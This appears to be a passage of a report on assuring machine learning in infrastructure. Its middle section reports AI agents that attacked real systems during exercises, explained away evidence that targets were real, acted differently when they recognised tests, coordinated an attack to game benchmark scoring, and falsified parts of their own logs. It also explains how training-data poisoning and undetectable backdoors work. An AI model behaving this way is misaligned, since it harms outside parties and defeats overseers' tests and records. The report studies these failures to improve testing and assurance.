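An attacker can also poison a model by adding harmful examples to its training data. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. If the trigger were a string of ten random letters, a tester typing random ten-letter strings would have a 1 in 141 trillion chance of hitting it on each try.

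Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, while 100 were not. This contradicts researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer because they train on more text.

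The largest models in the study learned from about 260 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Poisoning 0.1% of that would take about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Their 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the data. An engineer who inspected 10,000 randomly chosen tokens would have less than a 2% chance of seeing one from a poisoned document.

The backdoor in this experiment was mild and made the model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned a later stage of training to make models comply with harmful requests. But the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the leading models are much larger. A different backdoor, which switched the model's language, gradually weakened when the researchers continued training on clean data. A developer who trains on clean data for long enough after the poisoning might remove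 some backdoors without knowing they were there.

The figure of 250 may not apply to load forecasters or fraud models, which learn from different kinds of data. But fraud models are still exposed, because banks retrain them on records of past payments, including some made by fraudsters.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A supplier that trains the whole model has much more control than someone who slips a few documents into its training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a supplier could hide a backdoor that no feasible test would find.

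In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model on its own data and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor, and sells customers a service that tells them how to adjust a few minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model always approves it.

The first of the two main results in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" uses digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message. Only somebody with a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. If one input in 2¹²⁸ does, a tester who had tried a billion random inputs a second since the beginning of the universe would have had about a one in a trillion chance of finding one.

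A directed search would not help against a signature check either. The thief beat the fraud model by using its score to tell when a guess was getting closer, but a nearly correct signature fails just as completely as a random one.

This result assumes that the signature scheme is secure. Most cryptographers believe this of the schemes in common use. It also assumes that the tester can only send inputs and look at the answers. Someone who could inspect the model's internal workings might notice the extra machinery.

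The second result covers that case, but only for certain simple types of model. The supplier uses the correct training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the process. Even a tester who has the finished model and all its training data cannot detect the tampering without solving mathematical problems that researchers believe to be infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove this for the large neural networks in use today, and left open whether it holds for other training methods.

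Some protections remain possible even though the proof rules out detection. If the bank supplied the random numbers and could verify the training, the supplier could not tamper with those numbers. The bank could also add random noise to each application before the model processes it, which would disrupt the hidden signal. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the signal is, and too much noise would make the model useless. A little extra training isn't reliable protection, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

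In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a limit on attackers who can only poison the labels in the training data, which are the answers the model learns to give. The model has to learn the rule for which inputs trigger the backdoor from those examples. A defender with full access to the model and just as many labelled examples can learn the rule the same way. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor won't work. Experiments on four language models fitted this pattern.

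However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and Kaneko's proof assumes it has them. An operator that has never seen the backdoor in action may have none. Still, the two proofs suggest that a dishonest supplier is a more serious threat than an outsider who poisons data. This matters in British finance, which relies heavily on outside suppliers. A compromised supplier could also expose many operators at once, which Thapa and colleagues describe as a common-mode risk across otherwise independent organisations.

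### Coordinated manipulation of demand

All of these attacks target a model or its data. An attacker could instead try to disturb the grid by hijacking many internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and car chargers, and switching them on or off at the same time. Each appliance would be doing something it does every day, so a test of a single appliance would show nothing unusual.

*BlackIoT*, a 2018 study, simulated attackers using hacked high-wattage appliances to change electricity demand. It found local power cuts and, in the worst cases, large blackouts. In two of these, a 30% rise in demand shut down every generator in a model of the western US grid, and a 1% rise in a model of the Polish grid caused 263 lines to fail and affected 86% of demand.

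Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, replied that these simulations left out important protections. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, a grid's frequency falls, and automatic equipment disconnects selected groups of customers, though not hospitals, before the generators have to shut down. Overloaded lines also take time to trip. The earlier work studied frequency and line overloads separately, and its frequency simulations used models with no more than nine main junctions.

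Huang and colleagues included these protections in a model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 junctions. The earlier attacks caused no blackout in this model, so the researchers designed stronger ones. The most powerful, in which the attacker controlled more than 8 million air conditioners, could split the grid into islands and force it to disconnect some customers, but did not cause a system-wide blackout. The islands would be more vulnerable if something else went wrong.

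*MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) argued that an attacker who knew more about the state of the grid could do more damage than one who acted at random. *Uncovering Load-Altering Attacks Against N-1 Secure Power Grids* (2023) pointed out that earlier studies had covered only a few attack patterns and grid conditions, and itself used a method designed to find rare events. A grid that survives a selection of simulated attacks may still fail under the worst one. But the attacks in these newer scenarios are harder to carry out, because the attacker needs both a huge number of hijacked appliances and good knowledge of the grid.

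AI data centres may offer a more concentrated way to cause swings in demand. *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reports on a Zhejiang University study of whether hijacked cloud accounts could disturb a local grid by running jobs that use a lot of power. The attack is theoretical, and the headline goes further than the study, which concerns local grids. Cloud companies can also respond more easily than the owners of millions of air conditioners, because they can see the jobs on their machines and limit how quickly power use changes.

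### Can anyone estimate the chance of an attack?

Simulations can show what an attack might do, but not how likely it is. Route Fifty (2019) reported that an official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory considered attacks through household appliances unlikely, though they might become more likely in future. Huang and colleagues wrote that the power industry had not made large cyberattacks a priority because it thought they were very improbable and that preparing for them would cost more than recovering from them.

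Some attack rates are easy to measure. Banks see so many card fraud attempts that they can estimate next month's losses from this month's. Operators also have limited budgets, so they must choose which threats to guard against. Even an operator that refuses to estimate the chance of an attack makes a judgement about it when deciding whether to pay for protection.

Such estimates can be wrong because attackers, unlike storms, respond to what defenders do. Suppose 90% of past break-ins came through one type of login and 10% through another. If the operator secures the first, a simple forecast would be 90% fewer break-ins. But if all the attackers switch to the second, there will be just as many as before. In practice some would give up, but past records can't show how many.

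There is also very little data on rare attacks. If a type of attack has not happened in 20 years, the zero-failure bound supports only the claim that its yearly probability is below about 14%. Even that assumes that attackers' abilities and motives have stayed the same throughout.

An operator can sometimes make a sensible decision without a precise estimate of how likely an attack is. Suppose a successful attack would cost £2 billion, and a measure that prevents it costs £1 million a year. The measure is worth buying if the yearly chance of a successful attack is above 1 in 2,000. Experts who disagree about the exact probability may still agree that it is higher than that. If their estimates range from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20,000, the calculation does not settle whether to buy the measure, and a cheaper one may be the better choice. A measure that prevented the attack for £50,000 a year would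 be worth buying even at the lowest estimate.

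## Systems that behave differently when tested

Ordinary tests miss hidden backdoors, and they also fail when a system behaves well only during testing. This can happen without an attacker, and it makes even a long test record misleading.

### Why more tests do not help

Running more tests normally makes the estimate of a failure rate more certain. But if the system can tell a test from real use and behaves differently during tests, the sample is biased, and more tests make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

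Suppose a system never fails when it detects a test but fails on 1% of real demands. It will pass 10,000 recognisable tests, and the zero-failure bound will then support a claim that it fails on at most 0.03% of demands, when the true rate is 33 times higher. A million such tests would lower the bound to 0.0003%, but the true rate would still be 1%, about 3,300 times the bound. If the system could not detect tests, 10,000 of them would produce about 100 failures.

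A system that detects tests imperfectly can still bias the measured failure rate. If it mistakes a share m of the tests for real use, the measured rate is m × 1%. When m is 10%, the engineer sees about ten failures in 10,000 tests and reports a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure. Ten failures look like an ordinary result, so the engineer can't see the bias in the data.

The earlier bound for distribution shift allows any failure rate here, because the system can always tell tests from real use, which makes d, the size of the shift, equal to 1. The clues that reveal a test can have nothing to do with the task. For example, an engineer might carefully match the mix of storms and calm days to real use but leave a made-up company name in every test document.

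### Volkswagen's emissions software

Regulators traditionally test a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected this procedure. According to the agency's notice of violation, the software checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. A car that follows the official speed pattern while nobody turns the wheel is almost certainly on rollers.

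The software in the Volkswagen cars ran the full emission controls only during a test. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are a health hazard. Models with a larger engine emitted up to nine times the limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these model year 2009 to 2016 cars in the United States. The Congressional Research Service gave a reported worldwide total of 11 million.

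Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, found the discrepancy by measuring cars' exhaust on the road with portable instruments. They tested only three cars, two of them Volkswagens. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits their 2014 results with raising the questions that led regulators to the software. Volkswagen eventually admitted that its cars had a second calibration, meant to run only in certification tests.

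A few road trips revealed what years of laboratory tests had missed, because the software did not detect that the cars were being tested on the road. A week after its first notice, the EPA said it would screen for such "defeat devices" in its regular oversight.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their rule deliberately, and investigators could look for it in the code. A machine learning model might learn a similar rule during training without anyone intending it, and that rule would not appear as a line of code.

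### Evaluation awareness in AI models

Researchers say a model shows evaluation awareness when its output identifies a situation as a test. The term does not imply that the model is conscious. They usually measure evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, or by asking the model afterwards what the task was for. Both methods can underestimate it, since a model's output does not always include everything that affects its behaviour.

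Some of the most detailed evidence comes from an incident during testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model a practice hacking exercise with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that the model had gone beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

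*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was a freak event. It put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each repeated two to five times, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
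| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also identified the exercise as a test of their conduct much more often. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in 2% of runs, although it gave the right answer 45% of the time when asked afterwards. In replays of the original incident, Opus 5.5 generally did not attack when its reasoning mentioned that it might be undergoing a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

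With no attempts in 300 runs, Opus 5.5 would have a zero-failure bound of 1%, or 3% if repeats of the same scenario add nothing new. If the model had recognised 80% of the runs as tests, only the other 60 would be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the bound for that behaviour would be 5% even before allowing for repeats. If it had recognised all 300, the runs would provide no bound for that behaviour.

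Some evidence suggests that conduct really did improve. Anthropic found that its newer models reasoned with less bias on a separate evaluation, and that more training on appropriate behaviour reduced the bias. However, the models might have recognised that evaluation as a test too. GPT-5.5's clean record has a different weakness. Its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles as the reason for stopping, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

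A model can also behave worse in a test because it has worked out that the test environment isn't real. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results it received as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with less than 10% for most of the other models. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, though the attacks still went beyond its instructions.

Results also vary greatly between tests. In Anthropic's simulated version of an earlier incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In AISI's exercises, the rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1% and 0.3%. The two teams set different tasks and counted different actions, but the gaps are so large that neither test's results can be used to estimate the failure rate in actual use.

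### When a model treats reality as a test

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the case that most worried Anthropic, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

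In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its view after researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly identified the systems as real in only about 1% of its reasoning steps.

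Reminding the model which systems were in scope helped, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replayed the AISI incident with a simulator in place of the internet. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the software maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in all 25 replays that included all 16 statements. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 replays.

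They also found that the model's invalid arguments all favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. For example, the model treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such files. The replays were simulated, so the model had some reason to doubt them, but it had wrongly drawn the same conclusion in the original incident, which was real.

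This explanation doesn't fit an incident in which another Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This suggests that the model failed to check whether it had permission, which clearer instructions might prevent.

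Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no indication of behaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. But many of those transcripts covered tasks where nothing comparable could have happened, so the scan cannot show how often an agent would fail on a live system.

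### Many agents acting together

Each of Anthropic's incidents involved agents working alone. In July 2026, OpenAI tested whether its agents could exploit known software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

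Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined in even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so mistaking reality for a simulation does not explain their behavior.

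Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. One acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would gather information for the group. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, whereas the trading programs in earlier simulations learned to collude without communicating.

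Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering a way to leave messages for the others. A trial of 100 agents has about a 1% chance of including such a discovery, but a run of 20,000 has an 86% chance. Once one agent has left messages, the others can find them without having to discover the method themselves.

The investigators, from METR and the research group Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI. Their counts are approximate because they lacked some of the data and had to use error-prone AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, so a tester who relies on an agent's own log may overlook some failures.

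### What this means for infrastructure now

Hardly any of this applies to a narrow load forecaster. It is trained only for accuracy, its inputs look much the same in a test as in service, and it can only produce forecasts. A dishonest supplier could tune one to pass the buyer's acceptance test, as Volkswagen did with its cars, but the operator would soon notice by comparing the forecasts with actual demand.

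General-purpose agents are more likely to behave differently when tested, because they read the documents and messages around a task, which often reveal whether it is an exercise. Infrastructure operators hold emergency drills and try out changes on copies of live systems. An agent that recognised the drills might pass all of them and still act differently in a real emergency. If it mistook a real emergency for a drill, it might disconnect a power line that it would otherwise leave alone.

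Models sometimes make the second mistake in ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model, which reports that in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic the model showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation. At the same rate, an agent handling 1,000 tasks a day for a utility would make this mistake in about eight of them. Most of these cases would probably be harmless, since thinking a task is simulated need not change how a model does it.

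Few banks or grid operators have given AI this much control so far. The AISI study covers only cybersecurity exercises, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. But Järviniemi and colleagues suspect, on indirect evidence, that training favours models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. If they are right, an agent under pressure to restore power could also explain away signs that its plan was unsafe.

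An operator that uses no agents could still be harmed by someone else's test. In a test, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company's name resembled the fictional target's. An agent told to attack a fictional water utility could attack a real one for the same reason.

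## Safety cases and engineering standards for learned components

Test results alone are weak evidence about a system that can recognise a test, shares faults with other systems or faces an attacker. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power, rail and defence therefore combine test results with design reviews, hazard analysis and other evidence in a safety case. Researchers and standards bodies have recently adapted this approach to machine learning.

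### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a load forecaster is safe enough for scheduling power stations. An argument divides that claim into narrower ones, until each is simple enough to support directly with evidence such as test results. Assumptions are statements that the argument relies on but does not prove. A defeater is a doubt that would undermine a claim even if all the evidence for it were accurate. For example, a claim that two forecasters are independent could be wrong even though both pass their tests, because they use the same weather service.

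*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a safety claim applies only to a particular use in particular surroundings. The same forecasting model could be safe for a utility with plenty of spare power stations and unsafe for one with few. Engineers often save work by reusing the structure of an earlier safety argument, but Paterson and colleagues warn that this is dangerous if the argument doesn't suit the new system.

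### A small safety case for a load forecaster

Suppose a utility keeps 3,000 MW of spare capacity, so a forecast is dangerous only if it is more than 3,000 MW too low. A second forecaster checks the first, and operators start extra power stations if either one predicts high demand. The safety case might rest on three claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The main forecast is rarely more than 3,000 MW too low | No such error on 3,650 past days | Weather readings are genuine |
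| The second forecaster rarely makes the same error | It was that far out on fewer than 1 day in 100 | The two forecasters fail independently |
| Spare capacity covers smaller errors | Availability records from the power stations | The spare power stations work when needed |

By the zero-failure bound, the main forecaster makes a dangerous error on at most about 1 day in 1,200. Multiplying this by 1 in 100 gives a dangerous shortage on 1 day in 120,000, or about once in 330 years.

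A common-cause failure would make the second claim false. If half of the main forecaster's dangerous errors come from cold fronts that a shared weather service misses, the second forecaster will make those errors too. The utility could then face a dangerous shortage on about 1 day in 2,400, 50 times the rate claimed in the safety case.

The third claim could fail in a cascade. Severe cold raises demand and can also disable power stations, as it did during Winter Storm Elliott. If the cold disables 2,000 MW of the spare capacity, a forecast that is 1,500 MW too low would pass the test but leave the utility 500 MW short, and overloaded equipment may then start to disconnect.

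A strategic failure would undermine the first claim. An attacker who can alter weather readings can do so on an evening when spare capacity is already low. Ten years of genuine readings provide almost no evidence of how the forecaster responds to false ones.

Recording these doubts in the safety case lets the utility act on them. It could buy data from a second weather service, hold more capacity in extreme cold and check where its readings come from. If it cannot remove a doubt, it should make a weaker claim.

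### The six stages of AMLAS

The best-known method for building such a case is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Scoping: engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. A car's vision system might have to identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away.
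2. Requirements: they turn this into properties they can measure, such as locating each person to within 5 pixels. These must cover both accuracy and robustness, for example to changes in lighting.
3. Data: they specify what the data must contain, then collect separate sets for training, internal testing and final verification.
4. Learning: they train the model and check it on the internal test data.
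5. Verification: they test the model on data that had no influence on its training.
6. Deployment: they install the model in the full system and check that the system still meets its safety requirements.

Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and engineers can find a problem at one stage that requires them to return to an earlier one. For instance, if verification shows that the model misses pedestrians at night, they may need to collect more night-time data.

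The second stage is important because a model can meet a badly chosen requirement and still be unsafe. Hawkins and colleagues note that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than reading it as 70, although both count as one error in an accuracy score. Average error would be a similarly poor requirement for a load forecaster, since underestimating demand is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

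The third stage can reveal problems that an accuracy score does not show. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney failure that doctors would use for both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from men. They also cite a study of eye disease in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when specialists settled their disagreements about the correct labels instead of taking a majority vote.

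*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. The team believed this was the first comprehensive use of the method by people who had not developed it. The system ran only in a simulator and under deliberately narrow conditions, but the method still required 34 items of evidence. Simulated data was particularly limited as a source of negative examples, meaning objects that the system should not mistake for pedestrians.

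AMLAS covers only the learned component. It assumes that engineers have already worked out the right safety requirements for the whole system, and it includes security only where it affects the safety of the model's output. The utility's doubts about shared weather data and frozen power stations would therefore belong mostly in a wider safety case. York's later SACE method, described in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, covers the whole system in its environment, but somebody still has to decide whether "the system" means one robotaxi or the whole fleet and its remote staff.

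Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models such as image classifiers, not for large language models. They report uses in healthcare, cars and aerospace. The second stage of AMLAS would be especially difficult to apply to an agent, because an agent's possible inputs are so hard to list.

### Estimating reliability cell by cell

The verification stage often needs an estimate of how frequently a model will fail in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, calculate one for classifiers by dividing the possible inputs into small cells. Each cell should be small enough that every input in it has the same correct answer. The engineer then estimates two numbers for each cell i: Qᵢ, the chance that an input in use falls in that cell, and pᵢ, the chance that the model gets such an input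 wrong. The overall failure probability is

p = Σ Qᵢ · pᵢ.

The earlier calculation for calm and stormy weather was a two-cell version of this. The main difference is that Dong and colleagues estimate pᵢ by testing many slightly altered inputs in each cell, so the result also reflects how robust the model is to small input changes.

A simple example with two numeric inputs used 62,500 cells. A plain average across the cells gave a failure probability of 0.30%. Weighting the cells by the operational profile raised this to 0.49%, because the model made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two categories, where inputs were also most common.

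This approach is harder to apply to images, which have far too many possible cells. For an underwater robot, Dong and colleagues compressed each picture from nearly 200,000 numbers to eight and tested only a sample of cells. In a simulated tank, the robot had to recognise six kinds of object, such as a pipe and an oil barrel. They also tested a real ground robot that recognised five traffic signs.

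Training on deliberately altered pictures reduced the underwater robot's estimated failure probability. But it lowered the ground robot's accuracy score on ordinary pictures from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warned that this could make the robot less reliable overall. Testing only robustness, or only accuracy on ordinary pictures, would not have revealed this trade-off.

They use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, to work backwards from accidents and decide how low the failure probability needs to be. For example, the underwater robot could misidentify an object, steer erratically and hit a pipeline. They suggest using human divers' safety record as the target, but found little data on it.

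The cell method has a serious weakness where data is scarce. If a cell contains no labelled examples, the method treats the model's own most common answer there as correct, so a model that is wrong throughout the cell would appear to be right. This may help explain why the ordinary test error in the simple problem, 1.8%, was nearly four times the estimated failure probability. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimate to the model's robustness. They acknowledge that regions where the model performs very badly would need another solution, such as paying people to label more examples.

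Because the estimate averages over ordinary use, it also gives little weight to rare cells, which an attacker could seek out. It is therefore better suited to the part of a safety case that covers accidental failure, where it could supply the prior belief that conservative Bayesian inference requires.

### IEC 61508 and safety integrity levels

Safety cases usually refer to engineering standards. IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010, is the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical reactor. It sets a band of permitted failure rates for each safety integrity level. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce these bands along with the standard's guidance on how much failure-free use would support each level at 95% confidence:

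| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour, if continuous | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300,000 |

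The last column uses the strict end of each band. Entering a band takes a tenth as much evidence, which is why 30,000 tests were enough for level 4 in the earlier example. For a system that runs continuously, even entering the level 4 band takes 300 million hours without failure, or about 34,000 years for a single unit.

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) point out the oddity that the standard requires a safety function to meet a numerical target but doesn't require anyone to show that the software inside it does. Instead, the standard recommends methods for developing the software. They knew of very few cases in which a developer had adequately demonstrated the software's reliability.

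IEC 61508 allows for common-cause failure through the factor β from the earlier voting formula. Engineers score how well they have separated the backup channels and how much the channels differ, and the score gives a β between 0.5% and 10%. If two channels each fail on 1 demand in 1,000 and β is 5%, they fail together on about 5 demands in 100,000, which is in the level 4 band.

But the allowance is for hardware. If both channels run the same learned model on the same input, and all their failures come from the model, β is effectively 100%. The pair then fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the same as a single channel, and reaches only level 2. An engineer who used the hardware figure would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 20.

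### Standards for cars and aircraft

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Both standards deal mainly with malfunctions. Burton (2022) explains in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that a learned model can be dangerous even if its hardware and code work perfectly. For example, a pedestrian detector may perform badly in heavy rain because its training data included too little of it.

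ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such performance limits. Engineers have to set numerical criteria for acceptable risk, look for conditions that cause dangerous behaviour and estimate the remaining risk from conditions they haven't found. Burton cautions that measured failure rates usually won't be enough on their own, because nobody knows exactly how often each condition occurs on the road.

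ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas in both vehicle standards to AI, including its training data. UL 4600 instead requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. It sets no pass mark for safety, so a company has to argue for its own. Koopman, who commented on the San Francisco blackout, was the main author of UL 4600. The third edition, from 2023, added material on self-driving trucks.

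The aviation sector is more sceptical of software failure rates. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires more checking when a failure would have worse consequences, but does not convert that checking into a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor also report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not accept good development practice as the only protection against a shared fault that could disable all of an aircraft's flight controls.

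DO-178C assumes that engineers can trace software to written requirements, which is difficult when a model learns from examples. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's first usable guidance for machine learning, which covered systems that assist a person. In 2024, EASA extended the guidance to systems that work in a team with people.

| Standard or method | Shared faults | Effects beyond the product | Attackers |
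|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Numerical allowance for hardware | Harm to people and surroundings | Engineers must consider security |
| ISO 26262 | Analysis of failures that vehicle parts share or pass on | Harm to other road users | Mostly left to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434 |
| ISO 21448 | Search for conditions that trigger failures | Harm to other road users | Excluded |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety analysis of AI parts and their data | Behaviour of the vehicle | Mostly left to ISO/SAE 21434 |
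| UL 4600 | Part of the safety case | Other road users and supporting infrastructure | Requires a security plan but doesn't prescribe its contents |
| DO-178C and EASA practice | Extra protection for flight controls | Safety of the aircraft | Left to separate standards |
| AMLAS | Left mostly to the system's safety case | Left to the system's safety case | Included only where safety is affected |

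ISO 26262 comes closest to covering cascades, but it deals with failures that spread inside one vehicle. None of the standards in the table limits how many robotaxis in a fleet may stop at once or how much demand a group of data centres may disconnect. Legal rules can add such limits, and a company can include them in its own safety case. Covering attackers in a separate standard is reasonable if specialists handle them better, but the safety and security teams then need to compare assumptions. Otherwise the safety team may rely on weather readings that the security team knows are easy to alter.

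### Confirmation bias and paper compliance

The people who write a safety case usually want to show that the system is safe, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. They may also treat the case as paperwork. Both happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had become a box-ticking exercise, undermined by a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

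An assessor could make a similar mistake with AMLAS by checking that all 34 items of evidence exist without judging their quality. The National Academies committee recommends that a separate team handle verification and write its own data requirements. It also suggests that several teams write the requirements independently, since differences between their versions can reveal mistakes.

Assessors can also test the assumptions in a safety case. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who said that a program did not depend on GPS and had been designed to avoid it. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Without that test, the safety case would have included a false assumption, and a single jammer could have disabled every nearby copy of the program.

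### How confident should an assessor be?

A safety case may include precise failure rates but no estimate of how likely the whole argument is to be sound. Suppose an argument depends on ten assumptions, and an assessor is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Without independence, it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how the doubts overlap.

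Daniels and Tudor think much of the statistical work on software reliability gives false confidence. They describe a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day.

Ladkin and Littlewood are less opposed to statistics but set strict conditions. A company might have records of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and want to use it at level 3. That record is more than enough only if future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones, and they doubt that anyone could show this. They object to how companies use the calculation, so failure rates could still be used for simpler systems whose inputs engineers can control.

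*Assurance 2.0*, a 2020 manifesto by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, calls for stricter safety arguments. Engineers have to justify each step and keep looking for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong, and record them. They also judge evidence by how well it distinguishes a true claim from a false one.

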